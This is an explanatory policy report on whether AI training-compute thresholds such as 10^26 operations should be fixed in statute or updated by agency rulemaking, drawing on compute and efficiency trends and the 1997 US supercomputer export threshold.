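# Fixed statutory compute thresholds versus thresholds updated by agency rulemaking

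## What a compute threshold does in an AI reporting law

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a law covers an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A company that trains a model above the threshold takes on legal duties, such as telling the government about the model, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Most US laws and bills on the largest AI models set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication.

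Legislators who include a compute threshold in a reporting law have to pick a number and decide who may change it later. They can fix the number in the act, so that only a new act can change it, or leave it to an agency, which changes it by issuing a rule. They can also combine the two, for instance by writing a starting number into the act and letting an agency adjust it within limits. AI training changes quickly enough that this decision starts to matter within a few years of the law's passage.

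### Training compute and how to estimate it

Developers train a model by running it over a large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes this total from the speed of the hardware. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, so it can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that speed, roughly 10,000 of the chips would need a full year to perform 10^26 operations.

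The legal threshold is a total number of operations, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, likens to the distance a car has traveled. People often confuse this total with a rate, which would be the car's speed. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* (2024), describes the US threshold as a number of operations per second, and so does *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

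A developer can estimate that total before training starts, from two quantities it has to choose anyway: the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The usual rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

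Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 4 percent short of 10^26, so a law with that threshold would not cover the model unless it were trained on more data, such as 42 trillion tokens. The rule for estimating compute is crude, but it matches published estimates well. For Falcon-180B, an openly released model with 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, it gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations, the same figure as in *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024).

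Whether a model near the threshold crosses it can depend on which compute the law counts. The formula covers only the main training run. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to shape its behavior. Heim and Koessler put the extra compute at usually around 1 percent of the main run, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. The example above would stay under the threshold with 1 percent added, but 14 percent would put it over, at 1.09 × 10^26.

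### Why legislators use it

A reporting law that applies during development needs a test that a company can apply before it has built the model. Training compute meets this requirement because companies plan large runs carefully, given their cost, and so know in advance roughly how many operations they will use. A model's capabilities can't be tested until the model exists. Outsiders can also check compute. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

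Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold can help a legislature exempt small firms and universities. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, estimated the cost in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), assuming Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed and rented for $2 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million, or $104 million with a 50 percent allowance for bugs and failed runs. A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much. These are 2024 prices, and the same number of operations gets cheaper as chips improve.

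The most important reason, and the most disputed, is that compute correlates with capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater ability at practical tasks, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Greater ability can mean greater risk if someone misuses the model or it fails in an important job. Heim and Koessler concede that all three links, from compute to prediction error, from error to ability, and from ability to risk, are imperfect, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk."

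Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks the compute threshold is too crude to use in its present form. She lists small models that outperform much larger ones, including Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters and easily beats Falcon-180B. That comparison is by parameter count, and a small model can still use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough data. But her point also holds when these two models are compared by compute. Meta reported training Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the formula above took about 7 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of Falcon's total.

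Heim and Koessler answer that a threshold should serve only as a first filter, identifying models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine what precautions their developers must take. They add that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and less final the duties based on it should be. This seems right, and it means Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law that restricts models above the threshold than against one that makes their developers file reports. However, the filter misses dangerous models below the threshold. Compute spent at the time of use adds to that problem because, as Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a model can become more capable by working longer on each answer.

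### Covering too much and too little

A low compute threshold risks being over-inclusive, which means that it covers cases the law's objectives give no reason to regulate. A high threshold risks being under-inclusive, which means that it leaves out cases it should cover. Anderljung and colleagues use these standard legal definitions in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023).

Whether a threshold is under-inclusive or over-inclusive depends on the law's purpose, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the fit. *Data-Centric AI Governance* lists GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 operations and Google's Gemini 1.5 at 5.0 × 10^25, and objects that models already good enough for harmful uses fell below the 10^26 line. That line is plainly under-inclusive if the law is meant to watch every model that could help someone do harm. But one would expect a law meant to give the government early warning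 of models more powerful than any yet released to set its line above GPT-4. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz raised the opposite concern, asking on a podcast what would happen if 10^26 turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. That would be a serious worry if the law banned such models, but a reporting duty would let the company build the model and require it to do some paperwork.

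### Statutes and regulations

The definition of a covered model can be set in a statute, which a legislature passes, or in a regulation, which is a binding rule that a government agency issues under authority granted by a statute. The Institute for Law & AI compares the two in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (2024). Passing a statute is slow and difficult because a bill can fail at many points. Agencies can usually write more detailed definitions, draw on specialist staff and revise the text more often. However, a statute has greater democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court, since several of the arguments that defeat a regulation do not work against a statute.

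Changing a US regulation is procedurally easier than passing an act, but it is still slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, respond to them and publish a final rule. The institute estimates that this takes from several months to several years.

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through an executive order, which is a president's instruction to the executive branch rather than a statute or an agency rule. Such an order rests on powers that earlier statutes gave the president, and the next president can cancel it in a day.

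### Where 10^26 came from

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It invoked the Defense Production Act and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The order described these models in words, as having tens of billions of parameters and performing well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

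A company could not easily tell from that description whether it had to report. So section 4.2(b) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required the Secretary to define technical conditions and update them "as needed on a regular basis." Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The same interim clause covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

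Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, and said in its Federal Register notice (2024) that it expected to update the technical conditions as the technology advanced. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked the order, including its instruction to keep the threshold current, through Executive Order 14148.

Section 4.2 gives no reason for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations. Hooker looked for a justification across the policies that use compute thresholds and concluded that none of them justified its number over a larger or smaller one. The figure had appeared in print three months before the order, when Anderljung and colleagues suggested in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a regulator might treat any broadly capable model above "for example" 10^26 operations as potentially dangerous. They noted that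 such a model would cost close to or more than $100 million in compute, and said explicitly that they had no definite recommendation. No public record appears to show that the order's drafters took the number from them.

The best available explanation for the threshold of 10^26 operations came after it was set. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the figure was chosen partly because the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so 10^26 was a significant step into unknown territory. People who had worked on the rules similarly told the Associated Press that the threshold was an imperfect starting point for distinguishing existing systems from the next generation. State Senator Scott Wiener, who put the same figure into a California bill in 2024, defended it as a way to exclude models that evidence already showed could not cause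 critical harm.

This suggests that 10^26 was a round number a little above the largest models of 2023. Nobody had measured a danger that begins there. That matters for who should be able to change the threshold, because a threshold set just above existing models stops singling out unusually large ones once ordinary models cross it. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

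### The position in December 2026

The order is gone, but its number has spread. CSIS traces the high thresholds in US state bills to it.

| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | State legislature |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | State legislature |
| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission |
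| US federal bills (none enacted) | Varies by bill | Varies by bill; some would let an agency move it within limits |

The 10^26 threshold in the first three rows began as a stopgap. The Biden administration meant for an agency to replace it, but the states then copied it into statutes that no agency can amend.

There are decent reasons to fix the threshold in statute. A company planning a training run two years ahead knows exactly what the threshold is, and so does a court. Fixing it also prevents a hostile administration from quietly raising it until it covers nobody, or an ambitious regulator from lowering it until it covers everybody. Anderljung and colleagues raised the latter concern, which they called "regulatory creep," about letting regulators define dangerous capabilities. The drawback is that the number becomes outdated, and the legislature may be too busy to update it.

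To keep an adjustable threshold up to date, an agency needs staff who understand AI training, the legal authority to change the threshold, and the willingness to use that authority. It must also decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and Heim and Koessler show that the answer is not obvious. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Cheaper computing brings smaller companies above the threshold, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless, both of which are reasons to raise it. A legislature that lets an agency set the threshold is therefore delegating a policy judgment as well as technical updates.

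Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have combined a fixed statutory compute threshold with later updates by an agency. The final version set the threshold at 10^26 operations, together with a training cost of more than $100 million, until the start of 2027. After that, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, would have set the compute figure by regulation, while the cost figure would have stayed in the statute for the legislature to change. If the agency had adopted no regulation by January 1, 2027, the 10^26 figure would have stayed in force until it did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

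## How a fixed compute number goes out of date

SB 1047 would have held its compute threshold at 10^26 operations for a little over two years before an agency could change it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models grows by a factor of five each year, or 25 over two years.

Larger training runs and cheaper chips push more models over a fixed compute threshold, while better training methods let capable models stay under it. Developers have also begun to spend much more compute after the main training run and while people are using the model, which makes training compute a poorer guide to what a model can do. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover models that don't need regulating while missing others that do. How quickly each problem develops depends on several rates of change,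 some of which researchers know much better than others.

### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

Training compute growth is the best measured of these rates. A summary by Epoch AI gives a central figure of five times a year, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Successive estimates have also stayed close together. In 2022 Epoch AI found growth of about four times a year for notable models between 2010 and 2022, and in 2024 its *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a figure of four to five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses five.

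Most of this growth comes from higher spending. The dashboard shows training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 each year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 49 percent. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives slightly different figures: hardware improves by a factor of 1.5 each year and investment grows by a factor of 2.5, so compute grows by a factor of just under four.

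Investment could stall, and a fixed number would then go out of date much more slowly, but it would still do so as chips improved. Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations cost $69 million in 2024. If chips keep improving at 49 percent a year, the same run would cost about $21 million three years later. The improvement comes in jumps, however. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

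The largest companies can already cross 10^26 easily. *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) estimates how many such runs a single site could complete in a month. GPT-4 took roughly 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so 20 runs of that size equal about four runs of 10^26. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, or about 47 runs of 10^26. At that rate, the site could complete a 10^26 run, which was at the limit of what anyone could do in 2023, in less than a day. No company would use a data center only for such runs, since it also needs the chips for experiments and paying customers.

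### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency pulls the other way. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score on some test. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need far fewer in three years:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 operations

That is less than 4 percent of the original figure, and low enough to fall under even the European Union's 10^25 threshold.

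The assumption of tripling goes back to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Two different methods give similar estimates of how fast efficiency improves. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of running openly available models at a given level of performance. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds that efficiency improves about threefold a year. This measures efficiency in running models, and training efficiency may improve at a different rate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models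 released between October 2022 and March 2025 to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It finds that methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year.

Newer estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test. Its main method gives a gain of six times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability and measures how fast that minimum falls. The figure of 60 is an average that depends on the author's subjective weights. The median is 16, and the author's overall guess is 20.

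Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these estimates with their ranges. Its author, who worked on some of them, adds a best guess of tenfold a year. The last column below applies each central estimate to a capability that now needs 10^26 operations.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Operations needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 3.7 × 10^24 |
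| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, author's overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.3 × 10^22 |

The ranges are very wide, even for the oldest estimate, whose interval widened when its authors updated their data. If the gain were only twofold a year, which every range allows, the capability would still need 1.25 × 10^25 operations after three years. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and tests become too easy to be useful after a few years, so each estimate rests on few data points. Some estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The Epoch author reports a criticism that dropping this assumption could reduce the growth rate in one of his own papers by up to a factor of nine.

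Some improvements also work better in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the transformer, which replaced it. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, points out that this can make one old invention look like a steady stream of new ones, because its advantage keeps growing as developers scale up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which capabilities would eventually stagnate if compute stopped growing. A developer who stays below a threshold would then miss much of the measured gain. The experiments went no higher than 10^18 operations, so applying their results near 10^26 is an extrapolation.

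Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance among the best models. Below that level, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one and gets much of its ability with less compute. This suggests that the first model to reach a new level of capability will usually be a large one that crosses the threshold, and that later models will reach similar capability with less compute and stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore still give the government early warning of new capabilities long after it has stopped covering every model that has them.

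*The Closing Window* (2026) treats those imitations as the main problem. It argues that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. It puts efficiency gains at 3 to 60 times a year. The top of that range is hard to believe as a sustained rate, since three years at 60 would reduce 10^26 operations to 4.6 × 10^20, which one A100 chip could perform in under three weeks. But the argument requires only a modest rate over a long enough period.

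### Compute spent after the main run

Until about 2024, developers used nearly all of a language model's training compute for pretraining, the main run over a large body of data, and roughly a hundredth as much for post-training, which shapes the model's behavior afterwards. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes how this changed with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The new techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though this rough estimate comes from limited data and varies with the test.

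OpenAI used the saving to release GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although it very likely used less training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, even as the largest training runs grew fivefold each year. The largest models in that period were often not the best, which is a problem for a law that uses size to identify the best ones.

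Progress in capabilities did not slow to match. The highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year.

The same Epoch post predicted that the effect on training compute would be temporary. Post-training compute was growing perhaps tenfold every four months and would soon take up a large part of the budget, after which total training compute would have to grow again. A threshold would then cover these models, provided that the law counts post-training compute. But growth would stay slow if pretraining data or suitable practice tasks ran short. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that GPT-4.5's disappointing reception strengthened doubts about scale within AI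 companies, but concludes that the race to scale up pretraining isn't over.

Compute at the time of use is a more lasting problem. A model can perform better by producing many answers and picking the best, or by reasoning for longer, without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that uses more compute when answering. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement. The paper also reviews existing compute-threshold regimes and finds that they all attach duties to training compute and none to compute at the time of use.

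Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Changing the threshold can't fully correct for this growth, because two models trained with the same amount of compute may differ greatly depending on how much their users spend on running them.

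### How many models are above the thresholds

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates used at least 10^25 operations. It thinks another 22 used fewer, but can't rule out that they reached that level. The newest entries date from mid-2025. Only two are estimated above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude figure is speculative, and its plausible range starts at half the 10^26 threshold. In a summary of its research, Epoch also lists xAI's Grok 4, which it calls the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

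The public record shows about three models above the threshold set by California, New York and Illinois. The true number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher. Sexton (2026) wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a May 2026 memo for the think tank Third Way, that only a handful of models were believed to have passed 10^26, but the research he cites is from 2025. The largest known model by training compute dates from mid-2025, more likely because companies have not disclosed larger ones than because they stopped building them.

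Even the older data are uncertain. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33 models and gives no figure for eight. Where a company published too little, the institute often estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-4.5 from its listed 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, across the threshold. The method also doesn't work for reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on compute at the time of use, so the count has become harder to make as those models have become the norm.

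Companies can still comply with the law, because they know how much compute they used. But people outside the companies who have to decide where to move the threshold lack some of the information they need. Reports filed under the law could supply much of what is missing.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected total training compute, divided it among larger and smaller models based on the pattern in earlier years, and counted the models above each threshold. Their 90 percent intervals are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP. They also project that each year will add more models than the year before.

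The paper also tests a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This captures a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. The count stays nearly level because the threshold rises with the largest run, so it keeps covering only the models near the top. A fixed threshold captures more new models each year as training runs grow and the size of a typical model gets closer to it.

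A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result with a different forecasting method. It combined projections of investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and the number of models released each year, and counted only notable models. Its median forecast was 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Steady growth between the last two dates would give about 120 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median of 81 but within their interval. Epoch's range is also wide, from about 10 to 80 models at the start of 2027, depending on how investment and competition develop.

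It is too early to say whether Kumar and Manning were right. By mid-2025, there were 33 known models above 10^25, which had accumulated over a little more than two years at about 15 a year. Reaching even the bottom of the interval would take about 20 more models a year until the end of 2028, which looks achievable. The three known models above 10^26 are well short of Epoch's forecast of 10 for the start of 2026, but missing disclosures could explain the whole gap. Reasoning models could also have pushed the real count below both forecasts, since developers put effort into post-training smaller models when they might otherwise have put it into larger runs.

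Counts of models also overstate the growth in regulated companies. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. If a law requires one safety plan per company, a new company crossing the threshold adds much more administrative work than another large model from a company already covered.

### Whether to raise or lower the number

People who see these forecasts usually conclude that a fixed threshold will become too low. Epoch AI writes that regulators will have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

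Heim and Koessler's argument that the threshold might need to be raised or lowered depends on what it is supposed to hold constant. If it is meant to cover models that pose at least a certain level of risk, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the rate of algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast it needs to fall, because the risk from a given capability can change too.

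The danger posed by a given capability could change with the balance between attackers and defenders. A model that finds software flaws helps criminals break into systems and helps companies repair them, and if the companies benefit more, the capability becomes less dangerous as it spreads. The number and skill of people who want to misuse AI may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the models. Society may also get better at handling attacks and failures. If these developments reduce risk faster than algorithms improve, the threshold should rise. Heim and Koessler also accept that regulators might need a threshold below the most advanced models if society adapts too slowly.

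They treat cheaper chips separately. A fall in the price of computing does not change the danger of a model trained with 10^26 operations, but it lets more companies train one. Raising the threshold to spare those companies or the regulator therefore means accepting more risk in exchange for lower costs. This distinction is useful because people often treat all technical progress as a reason to move the threshold in the same direction. Algorithmic progress is harder to classify, since it makes models below the threshold more capable and also lets smaller developers build models that once only large companies could.

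Nobody has good measurements of the factors that would justify raising the threshold on grounds of risk, which weakens the argument. Researchers can estimate a range for the growth of training compute, but they have no comparable figure for how well society is adapting. An agency could therefore defend almost any change by choosing which factor to emphasize. Society may not have long to adapt, either. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that new capabilities are likely to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year. Heim and Koessler propose frequent review, at least every couple of months, but an ordinary US rulemaking could not keep up with that schedule.

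A fixed compute threshold can become too low for one purpose and too high for another. Suppose the threshold is 10^26, training compute grows fivefold each year, and efficiency improves threefold each year. After three years, the threshold would have to rise to 1.25 × 10^28 to stay just above the largest models, but fall to 3.7 × 10^24 to keep covering the same capability. These differ by a factor of more than 3,000.

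Whether a fixed number ends up too low or too high depends on what the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to single out the few largest models, the number probably ends up too low, and both forecasts support this. If it is meant to cover every model above a given capability level, the number ends up too high, because developers learn to reach that level with less compute. If it is meant to cover models above a given level of risk, the direction depends on how well society adapts.

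Even in a law aimed only at the newest and most powerful models, a fixed threshold could be too high for a time. GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model at its release in August 2025. If Epoch's listed estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 used fewer than 6.4 × 10^25 operations and would have fallen below a threshold designed in 2023 to catch the next generation. That estimate may well be too low, because Epoch elsewhere guesses that GPT-4.5 used nearly as much training compute as Grok 4. That would put GPT-4.5 above the threshold, and GPT-5 could then be above or below it.

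## The supercomputer export threshold that Congress wrote in 1997

In November 1997, Congress required by statute that exporters notify the government before selling computers faster than 2,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) to buyers in 50 countries that posed a military or nuclear concern. The act let the President change the threshold, but only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. Less than two years after the act passed, a new Apple desktop computer exceeded the threshold.

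### A threshold based on speed

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated the figure from a computer's design, without timing the machine on a real task. A computer rated at 2,000 MTOPS could in theory perform two billion operations every second.

MTOPS measures speed, whereas the 10^26 threshold is a total number of operations. At 2,000 MTOPS, a computer would need about 1.6 billion years to perform 10^26 operations. This estimate treats the two kinds of operation as equivalent, which is only roughly right. Speed suits an export law because the exporter has to classify the computer before shipping it and can't know how long the buyer will run it.

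### Why Congress acted

Before 1997, the executive branch set these thresholds. They rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Exporters needed a license to sell a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there, or one above 7,000 MTOPS to any buyer there. For computers between those speeds, the exporter decided whether the buyer was a civilian.

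Companies soon shipped computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. In response, Senators Cochran and Durbin proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, that would have required a license at 2,000 MTOPS. Diamond's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* describes a House amendment that would have required prior written approval at the same speed. The final act required only notice, with a chance for agencies to object. President Clinton signed it on November 18, 1997, despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997).

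### What the act required

The export provisions are sections 1211 to 1215 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998 and are printed as a note in the U.S. Code. An exporter planning to send a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country had to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The exporter needed a license only if any of the five agencies objected in writing within 10 days.

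Section 1211(d) let the President establish a new performance level after consulting the same agencies. He had to send four congressional committees a report that covered, at a minimum:

- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one
- all militarily significant uses of computers at the new level
- the effect of those uses on US national security

The new level took effect when the waiting period ended. Congress did not have to approve it, and could stop it only by passing another act. The text did not limit how far the President could move the level, or in which direction. However, a report on computers between the old and new levels makes most sense for an increase. Congress limited his power over the list of countries more tightly. He could add a country freely, but removing one took a report and 120 days, and he could not remove China or Russia.

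Section 1213 required Commerce to check on each exported computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it arrived, and the original act gave the President no power to change that figure. He raised the notice level to 6,500 MTOPS in 1999, but Commerce still had to inspect every computer above 2,000 until Congress tied the inspection level to the notice level that October. Drafters of an adjustable threshold can make the same mistake if they repeat the number elsewhere in the act.

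*Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) put the system into effect on February 3, 1998. Commerce issued the rule without first seeking public comment on a proposal, because US law exempts rules that involve military and foreign affairs from that step. Exporters gave notice on the license application form, which Commerce estimated would take 52.5 minutes to complete.

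### How the levels changed

Besides the notice level, there was a higher level at which every exporter needed a license. The executive branch could raise the license level immediately but had to wait before a higher notice level took effect. In August 2000, it set both at 28,000 MTOPS and dropped the separate license level for military buyers. Reviews of the later changes give only one control level, which appears in the last column.

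| Announced | Notice level | License level for civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| November 1997 | 2,000 MTOPS, from February 1998 | 7,000 MTOPS, set in 1996 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS, from January 2000 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS, from August 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS, from February 2001 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | – | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | – | 190,000 MTOPS, from March 2002 |
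| February 2006 | – | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new metric) |

The notice level rose 14-fold in the three years after February 1998, or about 2.4-fold a year. Part of that pace came from the Clinton administration's promise in July 1999 to review the policy every six months, which the statute did not require and which a notice in the Federal Register (2000) repeats. Before then, the President had let 20 months pass without using his power to change the level. After January 2002, the level stayed the same for four years.

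In October 2000, Congress shortened the waiting period from 180 days to 60. *HR 3680*, a bill by Representatives Dreier and Lofgren, confirms the original figure, since it would have replaced "180" with "30" in section 1211(d). McLoughlin and Fergusson give the earlier period as 120 days, but that was the wait for removing a country from the list. The shorter period did not apply to the 28,000 level, because it covered only reports that the President submitted after the change became law.

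### The Power Mac G4

By October 1999, several single chips had passed 2,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers estimated AMD's 700 MHz Athlon at 2,130 and the 400 MHz Motorola G4, the chip in Apple's new desktop, at 2,469. Intel's 733 MHz Pentium III was still below the threshold, at 1,710.

Apple released the Power Mac G4 on August 31, 1999, and TechJunkie lists the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. Apple based an advertisement on the export rules. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the narrator said that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon, then called Pentium PCs "harmless."

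Retellings have exaggerated the restriction on the Power Mac G4. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes a ban on sales in 50 countries, but the act let Apple sell the computer to a civilian in any Tier 3 country if it filed a notice and no agency objected within 10 days. The President had also announced the 6,500 level, which would free the G4 from the notice requirement, about two months before the computer's release. Apple had to file notices in the last months of 1999 only because the waiting period for the new level hadn't finished.

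A threshold that nobody could change would have burdened exporters much more. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktops in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so at the original level exporters would have had to file a notice for nearly every office computer they sold in Tier 3 countries.

### What the notices caught

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the system repeatedly, mostly in reports titled *Export Controls*. *Export Controls* (September 1999) counted 938 notices over the first 13 and a half months. Agencies cleared 828, objected to 101 and returned nine as incomplete. Of the 101 exports that then needed a license, Commerce approved 16 and denied six. It returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales.

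At 52.5 minutes each, 938 notices took the whole industry about 820 hours to complete. That is a modest amount of work for stopping 85 sales that officials thought risky, but it doesn't account for delays. *High Performance Computers*, a 1998 Commerce Department review, noted that license approvals for Tier 3 routinely took more than 90 days.

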